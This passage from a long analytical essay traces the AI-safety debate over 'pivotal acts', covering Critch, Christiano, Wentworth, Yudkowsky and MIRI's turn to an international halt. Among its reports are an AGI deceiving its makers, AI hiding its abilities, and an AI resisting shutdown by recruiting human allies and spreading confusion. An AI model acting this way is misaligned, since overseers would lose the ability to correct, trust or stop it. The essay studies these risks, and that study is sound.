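Critch also expected that a company planning a pivotal act would frighten its rivals and make them race. If one company means to shut down the others, a rival that comes second loses its influence over the future and its chance to try its own ideas about safety. Employees who change jobs tell rivals about the plan. Rivals may even fear for their physical safety, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt someone. Critch argued that frightened developers take more risks.

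All of these are predictions. Critch described no laboratory that had suffered such harms, and he thought no successful one held the philosophy. The emails between OpenAI's founders, who feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, come closest to an example. Rivals can evidently fear each other's intentions before anyone announces a pivotal act. That supports Critch's account of how fear works, but it also suggests that giving up plans for pivotal acts would not end the race.

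### The racing argument as a game

*Claim*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of the racing argument. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A developer that races causes a catastrophe with probability p, which is worth −1 to both developers. Carrying on as before is worth 0. Building the first friendly AI is worth u₁ to the developer that does it and a smaller amount, u₂, to the other.

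Suppose the winner can immediately control all other AI development. The world then takes only one gamble, even if both developers race. A developer whose rival is already racing can expect:

racing too = (1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p

holding back = (1 − p)u₂ − p

Racing is always better than holding back, by (1 − p)(u₁ − u₂)/2. Holding back would not make the world safer, because the rival is taking the gamble anyway, so a developer may as well try to win.

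If the winner cannot control the other developer, both gambles go ahead, and the world survives only if both turn out well:

racing too = (1 − p)²(u₁ + u₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]

With invented values of p = 50%, u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 0.1, one developer's expected results are as follows.

| What the developers do | Winner can stop the other | Winner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| This developer races alone | −0.25 | −0.25 |
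| Only the rival races | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Both race | −0.35 | −0.675 |

A developer whose rival is racing does better by racing too if a pivotal act is possible (−0.35, against −0.45 for staying out). If a pivotal act isn't possible, racing is worse than staying out (−0.675 against −0.45), so one of the two developers should drop out. With these values, a race between both developers can last without a pivotal act only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 15%.

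Mutual restraint can survive a small chance of error even when the winner can take control, contrary to another claim in the post. In the example, a developer should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to race. Restraint therefore depends on trust, which Critch expected plans for a pivotal act to destroy.

The same numbers also provide an argument for the other side. If both developers are going to race anyway, the world survives half the time when the winner can stop the loser and only a quarter of the time when it can't. The plan therefore makes a race more likely but less deadly. One commenter on Critch's post thought developers already had more than enough reason to race, in which case the plan adds little to the danger. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, describes a similar trap between the United States and China, a "suicide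 region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing to each other.

### Who should hold the off switch

Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, which he called Idea A, for "Alright". His example was a device that ruins electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, without a nuclear explosion. Such devices might stop an AGI that had leaked onto the internet, or one that an irresponsible country was building unsafely. He rejected Idea B, for "Bad", which is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. The equipment could be identical in both cases, but he objected to a private competitor preparing to use it on the others, particularly with the help of an AGI that might be deceiving its makers.

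Critch thought people arrived at Idea B through a fallacy. They start from the premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch accepted both premises with one small change, replacing "the group allows" with "the world allows", because the conclusion follows only if nobody but the developer can act.

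Critch believed that a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI. It could show these to neutral, influential people who had doubted that such things were possible, and they could then help bring in regulation. The company would therefore never have to act alone, by force, at the last minute. Critch wrote that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI, and one commenter asked to hear three of them.

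In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published that June, he gave the example of an "AI immune system" that many institutions might build together. It would make the whole internet, including satellites, far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

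Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would be enough. He admitted that the coordination would be very difficult, and he did not predict success. He claimed that the distributed route is safer, because the world changes piece by piece, and more practical, because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains or alarm everyone else by preparing to change the world alone.

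### The case under a fast takeoff

The harms of intending a pivotal act remain even if takeoff lasts only weeks. A laboratory still has to hire people in the years before takeoff, and those people still talk and change jobs. How far the damage spreads depends on how many years away AGI is, which is separate from how fast AI improves once AGI arrives. Racing and fear get worse, because a rival that waits to see whether the leader is dangerous will find out too late to respond. The laboratory's staff are also more likely to use their system rashly, since they have days instead of years to check it.

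Two commenters suggested ways around these harms. One thought the laboratory's earlier attitude hardly mattered, because once it had an aligned AGI it would ask the AGI whether to act alone and be persuaded to make the right choice. But this would not prevent the harms to hiring and trust in the meantime, and the minimal AGI that MIRI wanted would be a poor adviser on world politics. The other commenter agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but proposed a norm that good people who find themselves able to carry one out should do so. This would avoid years of plotting, but rivals who knew about the norm would still have reason to fear whoever was ahead.

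Critch's alternative depends much more on speed. Outsiders need to see something alarming and then have enough time to act on it. If AI systems look unimpressive until a few weeks before AGI, they get neither. How early the warning comes and who receives it are therefore important. Christiano's definition of takeoff doesn't quite measure this, because a laboratory could build something that frightens a government minister years before AI visibly changes world output. In November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported such fears inside both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. People close to the technology did have something alarming to point to, but a news story based on insiders' accounts is much weaker evidence than the demonstration Critch had in mind.

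The immune system would have the same problem. Several countries would have to design, approve and install the emitters, which could take years, so they would have to finish before a fast takeoff began. One reader described the general problem as a trade-off between technical and political ability. A plan would need no political skill if someone could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement, or no technology if a ruler could persuade everyone, but any realistic plan needs some of both. Critch liked this framing. A fast takeoff leaves little time for the political part, which pushes people back towards plans that rely on technology.

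The part of Critch's case that still holds in a fast takeoff shows that planning a pivotal act does harm, but not that the harm is too great. Anyone who accepts the necessity argument can agree that every harm on his list is real and still think avoiding extinction justifies them. Critch answered that argument by proposing an alternative that takes time.

### Replies from Wentworth and Yudkowsky

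John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued against the idea that demonstrations lead to regulation. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, despite frightening results and proposals for a ban. He thought AI would be harder to stop, since everybody knows what a plague looks like and no giant industry profits from making viruses more dangerous.

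Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act itself and ignoring the harm done by intending it beforehand. Wentworth answered that he had taken this harm into account. He cared about whether aiming to act alone would reduce the chance of extinction more than aiming to get the world's major governments to act together. Critch had listed the problems with acting alone but had never compared them with the difficulty of the alternative. Wentworth believed that acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for everyone else's reactions.

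Wentworth was right that the comparison was missing, but he gave no calculation for his own estimate either. Another commenter argued that a laboratory that destroyed the world's GPUs would have to defeat every government's armed forces and then more or less govern the world. That is not obviously easier than persuading governments. Wentworth replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments at all, and gave AI-driven propaganda as an example, though only to show the range of possibilities. After a year of greater government interest in AI, he wrote that he should probably lose some points for his original comment. Governments had not banned research into more capable AI, and he didn't expect them to, but they had moved slightly closer to doing so.

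Yudkowsky complained of vagueness, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he warned that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". In his view, a worldwide system that destroys computers is coercive no matter how many institutions helped build it.

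The technical discussion below his comment made the immune system look more like a weapon. An engineer who works on secure systems thought that a non-nuclear pulse device would still need a chemical warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile, possibly from the United States into China or Russia. Another participant doubted that anyone could detect rogue AI reliably. Detection errors would either shut down harmless computers everywhere or let the real danger through, and keeping the detector accurate as new AI appeared would require constant updates, each of which an attacker could exploit. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The options he thought might work included forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI.

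These replies seriously weaken the example, but they do less to weaken the distinction behind it. A country that installs emitters on its own territory under its own laws is in a different position from a company that attacks its competitors, even if both use the same device. A country that refuses to join, though, may find the difference hard to see. Yudkowsky himself later gave more weight to who uses force and how. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he starts from the libertarian saying that all taxation rests on the threat of a gun, then argues for "an important distinction between two different shapes of violence".

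### Pessimism about institutions

Several commenters thought that Critch had misunderstood people who favour pivotal acts, who in their view had considered outside help and expected it to fail. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suspected that some of the field's founders underestimated governments because of their libertarian background.

Critch answered in *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022). He had talked to about 100 people over the age of 30 who had worried about AI before it was fashionable, and at least 30 whom he knew personally had more or less given up on mainstream institutions after years of being ignored. He thought they were mistaking people's reaction to the weak AI of the past for a permanent trait of humanity. In another discussion, he said that "as tech gets scarier, we should have some faith"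 that people will become easier to persuade.

Some readers replied that the older generation was better informed. They said that people who try to steer large institutions usually become less hopeful, whatever their cause, and that governments' handling of COVID-19 had given them new reasons to. Another reader drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic because getting governments to listen had been easier than expected. A third said that the field had hardly tried, spending most of its money and labour on technical research and employing almost nobody to make its case to the public.

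This disagreement is partly about how persuadable governments are and partly about how long there is to persuade them. Someone could have kept the same view of takeoff and of anybody's right to act, but dropped the idea of a pivotal act after ChatGPT because politicians had started to pay attention. But Critch's optimism also assumes that AI becomes frightening some time before it becomes uncontrollable. One commenter on his June post said a central disagreement was over how continuous change would be. People look for one decisive act or many small ones depending on whether they expect sharp turns or smooth change.

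Rob Bensinger did not accept this description of his view. He did expect AGI to involve new kinds of thinking, not just a larger version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. But he compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock. He argued that if the only choices are to carry out the act or die, it doesn't matter how often sudden events decide the course of history.

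### The word "legitimate"

In the first version of his post, Critch hoped for "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader called the word "legitimate" a "conceptual smudge". For example, a critic of a COVID test developed in 2020 might say that it didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that the regulator hadn't approved it, or that the inventor's boss wouldn't allow it. Saying that the test "isn't legitimate" blends these claims, as if each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post. He removed the word and wrote of regulatory efforts "from a broader base of consensual actors" instead.

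The same distinctions are useful for pivotal acts. Somebody who calls one illegitimate may mean that it would fail, that it would do harm even if it succeeded, that no lawful authority has approved it, that the people affected have not agreed to it, or that they will find out and retaliate. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A government could lawfully order a raid on foreign data centres whose owners never consented. Wentworth imagined a harmless, self-spreading virus that would make everyone immune to all other viruses. It would save a great many lives without approval or consent. He thought releasing it would obviously be right, because official approval would take at least a decade.

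Takeoff speed affects some of these claims much more than others. If the laboratory is far ahead, the act is more likely to work and retaliation is less likely to matter, but a fast takeoff may or may not create that lead. Whether anyone has approved the act or consented to it is a separate question, although a fast takeoff leaves less time to ask. In his new wording, Critch settled on consent, the claim he had argued for least. Most of his post is about consequences, so a reader could accept nearly all of it without believing that consent matters for its own sake.

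### What people say and what they believe

Critch hoped his post would lead people to joke less about pivotal acts, because outsiders might take the jokes seriously. If it worked, people would talk about the idea less, which would look like a fall in support even if nobody had changed their mind.

Bensinger, who had guessed that most supporters of pivotal acts were already keeping quiet, objected to the social pressure more than to the argument. He argued that someone who thinks a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary, but sees a 10% chance that survival depends on one, should promote pivotal processes and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity is prepared either way. He offered to publicly encourage people to take processes seriously, though he gave them only a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if Critch and others would do the same for acts. Another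 reader complained that Critch had made the problem worse by advertising the hostile intentions he warned against and spoiling a neutral term that people needed for difficult discussions.

Silence could account for most of a decline in open support. Suppose that 40% of a hypothetical community think a pivotal act is necessary and three-quarters of them say so, for open support of 30%. Later, only 30% think so and only a fifth of those admit it, so open support is 6%. If they had remained as outspoken as before, it would have fallen only to 22.5%. Silence can also spread, because each supporter who goes quiet makes the view look rarer and therefore riskier to defend.

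There was also pressure in favor of pivotal acts. The commenter who raised continuity thought that such acts were the orthodox view on LessWrong and that people there dismissed gentler proposals as naive. This pressure and the half-serious jokes may have made early support look stronger than it was, so some of the apparent decline might not reflect a real loss of support.

Some public statements are therefore better evidence than others about why people stopped supporting pivotal acts. An AI company's disavowal is weak evidence, because the company would have to disown pivotal acts whatever its leaders believed. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a nonprofit that wants governments to trust it. Someone who defends a pivotal act despite the harm to their reputation is much more likely to mean it. The reasons people give can also be misleading. "I now expect a slow takeoff" offends nobody,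 so people may say it when their real reason is worry about their reputation or a loss of hope in alignment. It is more convincing if the person also changed other plans that depended on takeoff speed, or had said privately, before the subject became awkward, that a slower takeoff would change their mind.

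## Paul Christiano's two separate objections

Paul Christiano gave his own reasons for rejecting pivotal acts two months after Critch attacked the intention to carry one out. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements, most of which he stated without argument. Two of the disagreements are separate objections to pivotal acts, which makes the list useful for comparing the explanations of the decline. The fifth is that no single act needs to be pivotal, and the sixth is that a laboratory strong enough to carry out such an act would also be strong enough to rule.

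### Reducing the danger in small steps

Christiano thought that aligned AI could make the world safer gradually. It could speed up alignment research and help demonstrate the dangers of unaligned AI. It could also use up what he called "free energy", meaning whatever an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He gave no examples, but easy profits and badly protected computers would fit. If aligned systems have already taken the profits and secured the computers, an unaligned AI that arrives later has less to exploit. Christiano complained that the search for one decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and an unrealistic picture of what AI laboratories should do.

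This only works if AI becomes useful before it becomes uncontrollable. Christiano expected that it would because, as he had argued in *Takeoff speeds*, somebody will build a slightly worse version of any AI first. In 2022 he applied the same reasoning to AI research. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI that improves itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano expected AI to do research much as people do, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems and proposing changes, and to get better at it gradually. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about takeoff speed, and he found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much less plausible still.

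He also doubted that a dangerous AI would take everyone by surprise by hiding its abilities. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training weeds out systems that hold back. People should therefore see AI do something slightly less impressive before it can design molecular machines. Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't check the work of an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can safely rely on AI to do alignment research, which is the most important tool of the gradual approach.

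None of this requires the transformation to be slow in the everyday sense. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and he saw "a real chance that it's months". In the comments he explained that a large impact might mean AI raising economic output by 10%, and a transformed world might be one where output doubles every year or two. He also agreed that AI might seize power in an abrupt coup, that there might be no clear warning, and that the world might respond badly. In 2019 he had given humanity an even chance of rising to a challenge like this, but COVID-19 made him less confident.

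His argument therefore depends more on the order of events than on how long they take. Even if only a few months separate useful AI from uncontrollable AI, the useful AI can still do a lot of alignment research, because it speeds up that research too. Demonstrations of danger depend more on calendar time, because a legislature doesn't pass laws faster when AI research speeds up.

### Do small steps work in a hard takeoff?

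One reader compared Christiano's approach to life-extension advocates' hope that medicine will one day add more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. Safety researchers could gain time in the same way. But the reader thought this depended largely on a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, people would have to prevent anyone from deploying an AGI or be able to counter a superintelligence, and the reader asked whether any incremental actions could together achieve either.

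Another reader accepted that people could make the world safer bit by bit, but argued that they would eventually need to reach a stable state in which no AI or group of AIs could outgrow everyone else and gain decisive power. When everything is growing quickly, even a slightly faster grower can gain a huge advantage before its innovations spread. The proposals that seemed able to prevent this looked to the reader more like pivotal acts than a series of small improvements.

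Some arithmetic shows when this worry is serious. Suppose that a leading project and its rivals start out equal, but the leader's capability doubles six times for every five times that its rivals' does. After the rivals have doubled n times, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(n/5)

The leader becomes 64 times as capable as its rivals only after the rivals' own capability has doubled 30 times, to about a billion times its starting level. With yearly doublings this takes 30 years, long enough for the rivals to copy the leader or for governments to restrain it. With monthly doublings it takes two and a half years. If the rivals double monthly and the leader doubles twice as often, it takes only six months. The worry therefore applies only if growth is very fast, or if there is a large difference in growth rates that nobody closes.

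A third participant doubted that such a difference would last, because it is much easier to grow by trading. Suppose a company and the rest of the world split the gains from trade equally in absolute terms. If the company makes up 1 unit of a 100-unit economy and each side gains 1 unit, the company doubles while everyone else grows by about 1%. Once the company is half of the economy, equal gains mean equal growth rates. The participant cited the "Asian Tiger" economies, which slowed down as they caught up with rich countries, and Tesla, which started with a tiny share of the market and increased its revenue by about 50% a year for ten years. A company that refused to trade would avoid this limit, but it would have to make everything itself.

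This argument is reasonable for companies that need customers and suppliers. It is weaker for a laboratory whose AI does most of its research, because the laboratory can become more capable without selling anything, even if it still has to buy chips and electricity. The argument also assumes an equal split, but the sole owner of an AGI could probably bargain for more. The participant concluded only that trade makes a runaway leader "a bit less likely".

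Christiano accepted that small differences in growth add up over many doublings, but he thought the argument needed many more steps to get from there to a pivotal act. If the worry was misalignment, people could make alignment somewhat easier or slow the deployment of unaligned AI somewhat, and neither has to look like a pivotal act. He thought people could plausibly gain more than one year of delay for each year of work even without help from AI, and that AI could help them do better.

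Suppose that dangerous AI is T years away and that each year of work postpones it by b years. If b is less than 1, the danger arrives after

T / (1 − b) years

| Delay gained per year of work | Danger initially 5 years away | Danger initially 6 months away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 months |
| 6 months | 10 years | 1 year |
| 9 months | 20 years | 2 years |
| 12 months or more | Never arrives | Never arrives |

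Christiano pointed out that the delay only has to last until somebody solves alignment. If that would take unaided researchers 20 years and AI makes them three times as fast, they need a little under seven years. Pushing the danger back six months each year is then enough if it starts out five years away, but not nearly enough if it starts out six months away. He also suggested that modest changes in governance could lower the annual risk of catastrophe. Cutting it from 5% to 2% would raise the chance of surviving ten years from about 60% to about 82%.

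The formula overstates how much delay a late start can achieve, because it assumes that work causes delay immediately. A treaty, for example, delays nothing until governments sign it. Small steps could still add up in a hard takeoff, but people would have to take most of them before the takeoff began.

### A laboratory that could rule

Many of the pivotal acts Yudkowsky discussed would require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objected that the same power would let the laboratory "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. He also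 called such plans toxic, which is close to Critch's complaint about their institutional harm.

This objection is mainly about concentration of power. Christiano did not say that a laboratory lacks a mandate or that other people have a right to be consulted, so a reader could accept the whole passage without any view on legitimacy in that sense.

Christiano admitted that getting governments to restrict powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considered it much more likely than human survival was by Yudkowsky's own estimate. He argued that preferring to build an extremely powerful AI and seize control with it would require extreme confidence about how policy works, and that Yudkowsky didn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence. The comparison is most effective against someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. If someone puts the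 chance of aligning the AI and carrying out the act at 2%, ordinary policy work is the better option even with a 3% chance of success. If they think alignment is fairly easy and put the chance at 40%, policy work would need a chance above 40%.

A fast takeoff weakens Christiano's prediction about governments. If a laboratory goes from selling a useful product to having overwhelming power in a few weeks, ministers have little time to notice, agree on a response and carry it out, and the laboratory needs to maintain secrecy for much less time. Governments that expected this could monitor laboratories closely or take control of them beforehand, but they would have to be convinced years in advance. Ordinary policy work is also less likely to succeed, since most of it takes years.

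The objection to unchecked power is stronger if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, other companies, courts and armies could still resist a laboratory that tried to go beyond its announced aim, but in a fast one they might not be able to, leaving only the laboratory's promise to do one limited thing and stop. Christiano wrote in the comments that if concentrated power was the worry, the remedies would be "normal boring stuff like corporate governance". That is plausible for a company somewhat ahead of its competitors while courts can still enforce their rulings, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its shareholders, its regulator and the courts.

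Two replies to the post give a small hint of which objection other people found persuasive. One reader had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before seeing Christiano's list. Both lists included doubts that a pivotal act was the only way to prevent unaligned AI, and doubts about Yudkowsky's arguments for a fast takeoff. The reader did not mention the danger of giving a laboratory so much power, and so had independently reached only the objection linked to takeoff. Another reader agreed with nearly everything in the post and listed the exceptions, which included neither objection to pivotal acts. This reader accepted both objections without having settled the whole argument about takeoff, and had no confident opinion about the analogy with primate evolution, which is central to the dispute over sudden jumps in ability.

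Yudkowsky asked why the first reader had kept the list private, and whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. If they were, part of the apparent turn against pivotal acts in 2022 came from people voicing doubts they already had.

### What changed by 2026

Christiano's expectations have changed a good deal since then, so his is one of the few cases that can help separate the explanations. In the 2022 comments he guessed about a 15% chance of a singularity, meaning an explosive transformation by AI, by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. A reader told him that if he raised the first figure to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings, power concentrated in fewer places, and less from policy and coordination.

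The reader thought Christiano was picturing a world in which humans were still in control in 2035, with huge numbers of cheap, impressive AI systems that did not yet pose an existential threat. Minor disasters would have served as warnings, and there would probably be treaties. The reader thought this world had good chances but did not expect it to come about. If this reading of Christiano was right, a large enough change in his forecast dates should have restored some of the case for a decisive act.

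In the 2026 discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter wrote that Christiano had said in conversation a few days earlier that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own definition, a 40% chance. If so, his estimate for a fast takeoff had risen from about one in three to roughly 60%. This account is second-hand, and Christiano does not appear to have published the number. The estimate is also weak evidence of whether governments will have time to act. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls the definition arbitrary and complains that people easily read other assumptions into "slow takeoff", such as that the public will have woken up or that alignment will be much easier.

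Christiano's public warnings are better documented. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He estimated the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

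In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. His main short-term worry was that AI was doing more and more AI research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of that research. He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

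Christiano may have changed his mind about takeoff less than this suggests. The clearest change is in when he expects it. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, in one of his lectures, described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months, but he had already given that a real chance in 2022. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), thought that apart from the timing, Christiano was describing much the same world as he might have described in 2016.

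Christiano does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 whether his view of pivotal acts has changed. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought would take months and possibly a year. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admitted that few people shared his view. In the lectures he also argued for slowing down immediately, until developers have the means to slow down later. His proposal is quite different from a pivotal act, because a pause of six to twelve months would not end the acute risk period and this one would depend on the companies' consent.

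His hopes for alignment are also still similar to the argument for small steps. He told Patel that no current approach was more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and that he hoped AI systems would find the solution while they were rapidly improving. In 2022 he had expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became uncontrollable. He now thought the whole process might take only a few months.

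The reader's prediction therefore came only partly true. Christiano did come to expect faster progress and to worry more about governments' readiness, but he did not publicly turn to unilateral action. This would make sense if his objection to concentrated power did not depend on takeoff speed, but poor security could explain it just as well. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a laboratory slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. A laboratory in that position has no dependable lead, so it can't carry out a pivotal act even in the fastest takeoff.

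His silence is also hard to interpret because he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, but someone in that role could hardly recommend that a leading laboratory disable its rivals, whatever he thought of the idea.

In Toronto, he warned that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI had caused the crisis or a government or technology company was abusing it. He was describing an AI that had escaped control, but a laboratory attempting a pivotal act might have a system with the same abilities. This makes his old prediction that governments would respond effectively to a laboratory's bid for power look less certain than it did in 2022. The public would also find it hard to tell whether such a laboratory was preventing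 a catastrophe or seizing power.

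## MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI's leaders gave up on pivotal acts even though they never stopped planning for a fast takeoff. They now want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every kind of thinking. MIRI says "the only reasonable response" to the risk of extinction is to stop all AI development until somebody has solved alignment.

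### Losing hope in alignment

The 2017 plan required developers to build AGI from designs they could understand in detail, and MIRI was to help find such designs. It spent the next three years on this, mostly in secret. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. They had been looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern AI. Soares did not know whether the project failed because of its execution, its theory or the difficulty of the subject.

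His reasons for stopping were that the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and that alignment looked very hard. The first reason concerns the date of AGI, not the speed of takeoff. He did not mention governments or anyone's right to act. MIRI did not withdraw its 2017 plan, although it had lost confidence in the research meant to make it possible and considered other groups' proposals little better.

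In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He explained that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

Yet late that year a MIRI staff member, apparently Rob Bensinger, was still recommending pivotal acts to the companies building the most advanced AI. He had taken suggestions from colleagues but was speaking for himself. He advised them to look at all the acts that would end the acute risk period and aim for the one that was easiest to align.

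"Easiest to align" drew its meaning from a principle on Arbital that a project should judge an act more by how dangerous the AI's thinking has to be than by how risky the act looks from outside. An AI that searches every field of knowledge for ways to reach its goal is more dangerous than one that searches only within, say, materials science. The project should therefore choose an act that needs very few broad searches, make the AI get permission for each one, and check the results before going on. By this standard, a physically alarming act that takes only narrow engineering could be safer than a peaceful one that requires the AI to understand and persuade people.

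One reader objected that believing humanity needs a pivotal act is very different from recommending one to these companies. Such an act takes exceptionally good judgement, and the reader thought people who advance AI capabilities had already shown they lacked it. Bensinger's advice was for others. MIRI itself had no plan for solving alignment at the time and was looking for ideas that offered any hope.

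This advice helps to date the change. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own research two years earlier, yet at least one person there still thought a leading developer's best option was to attempt a pivotal act. So pessimism about alignment had not been enough to end support for the idea.

### The change of strategy in 2023

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the organization's new strategy in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The first priority was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication came second, mainly to support that goal, and research would probably rank below both.

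Bourgon explained that MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", meaning an aligned AI that somehow keeps others from building unaligned ones. This describes a pivotal act without using the term. MIRI changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its attempts to warn the public had gone better than it expected.

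His examples of the second were all from 2023. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had issued warnings, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon also reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances.

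Bourgon's post does not contain the words "takeoff" or "legitimacy", and he did not argue that a private group has no right to act for everyone. If this argument had persuaded MIRI, it would have had little reason to hide it. MIRI was about to approach governments, and it could only have gained by telling them that it had come to think such decisions belonged to them.

The table sorts the reasons that MIRI and its staff gave at each step, including a treaty they proposed in November 2025.

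| Step | Alignment difficulty | Political opportunity | Takeoff speed | Legitimacy or concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020: gives up its main research | Main reason, along with lack of time | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Late 2022: staff member recommends a pivotal act to developers | Determines which act to choose | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2023: puts policy first | One of two main reasons | The other main reason | Not given | Not given |
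| November 2025: proposes a treaty | Main reason | Admits that political will is lacking | A possible fast takeoff is a reason to hurry | Discussed in reply to critics |

Alignment difficulty is the most consistent reason for the change, and one employee's comment suggests that the change depended on it. Replying to readers of Bourgon's post, the MIRI employee wrote that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. But the timing suggests that politics triggered the change, because the pessimism was at least two years old and the public's reaction was new.

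Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose MIRI had once given a pivotal act a 10% chance of success and an international halt 1%. Losing hope in alignment lowers the act's chances to 2%, which is still better than the halt's. The events of 2023 then raise the halt's chances to 3%, and MIRI switches. If MIRI had kept its old confidence in alignment, the same events would not have made it switch. Bourgon similarly thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but still better than any other plan he knew.

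Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed with the diagnosis. She thought that MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run, and that persuading decision-makers at the laboratories would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. A reader doubted the pessimism itself, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A field can look hopeless shortly before somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, until Einstein showed that they had been using the wrong concepts.

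### What MIRI's leaders now expect of takeoff

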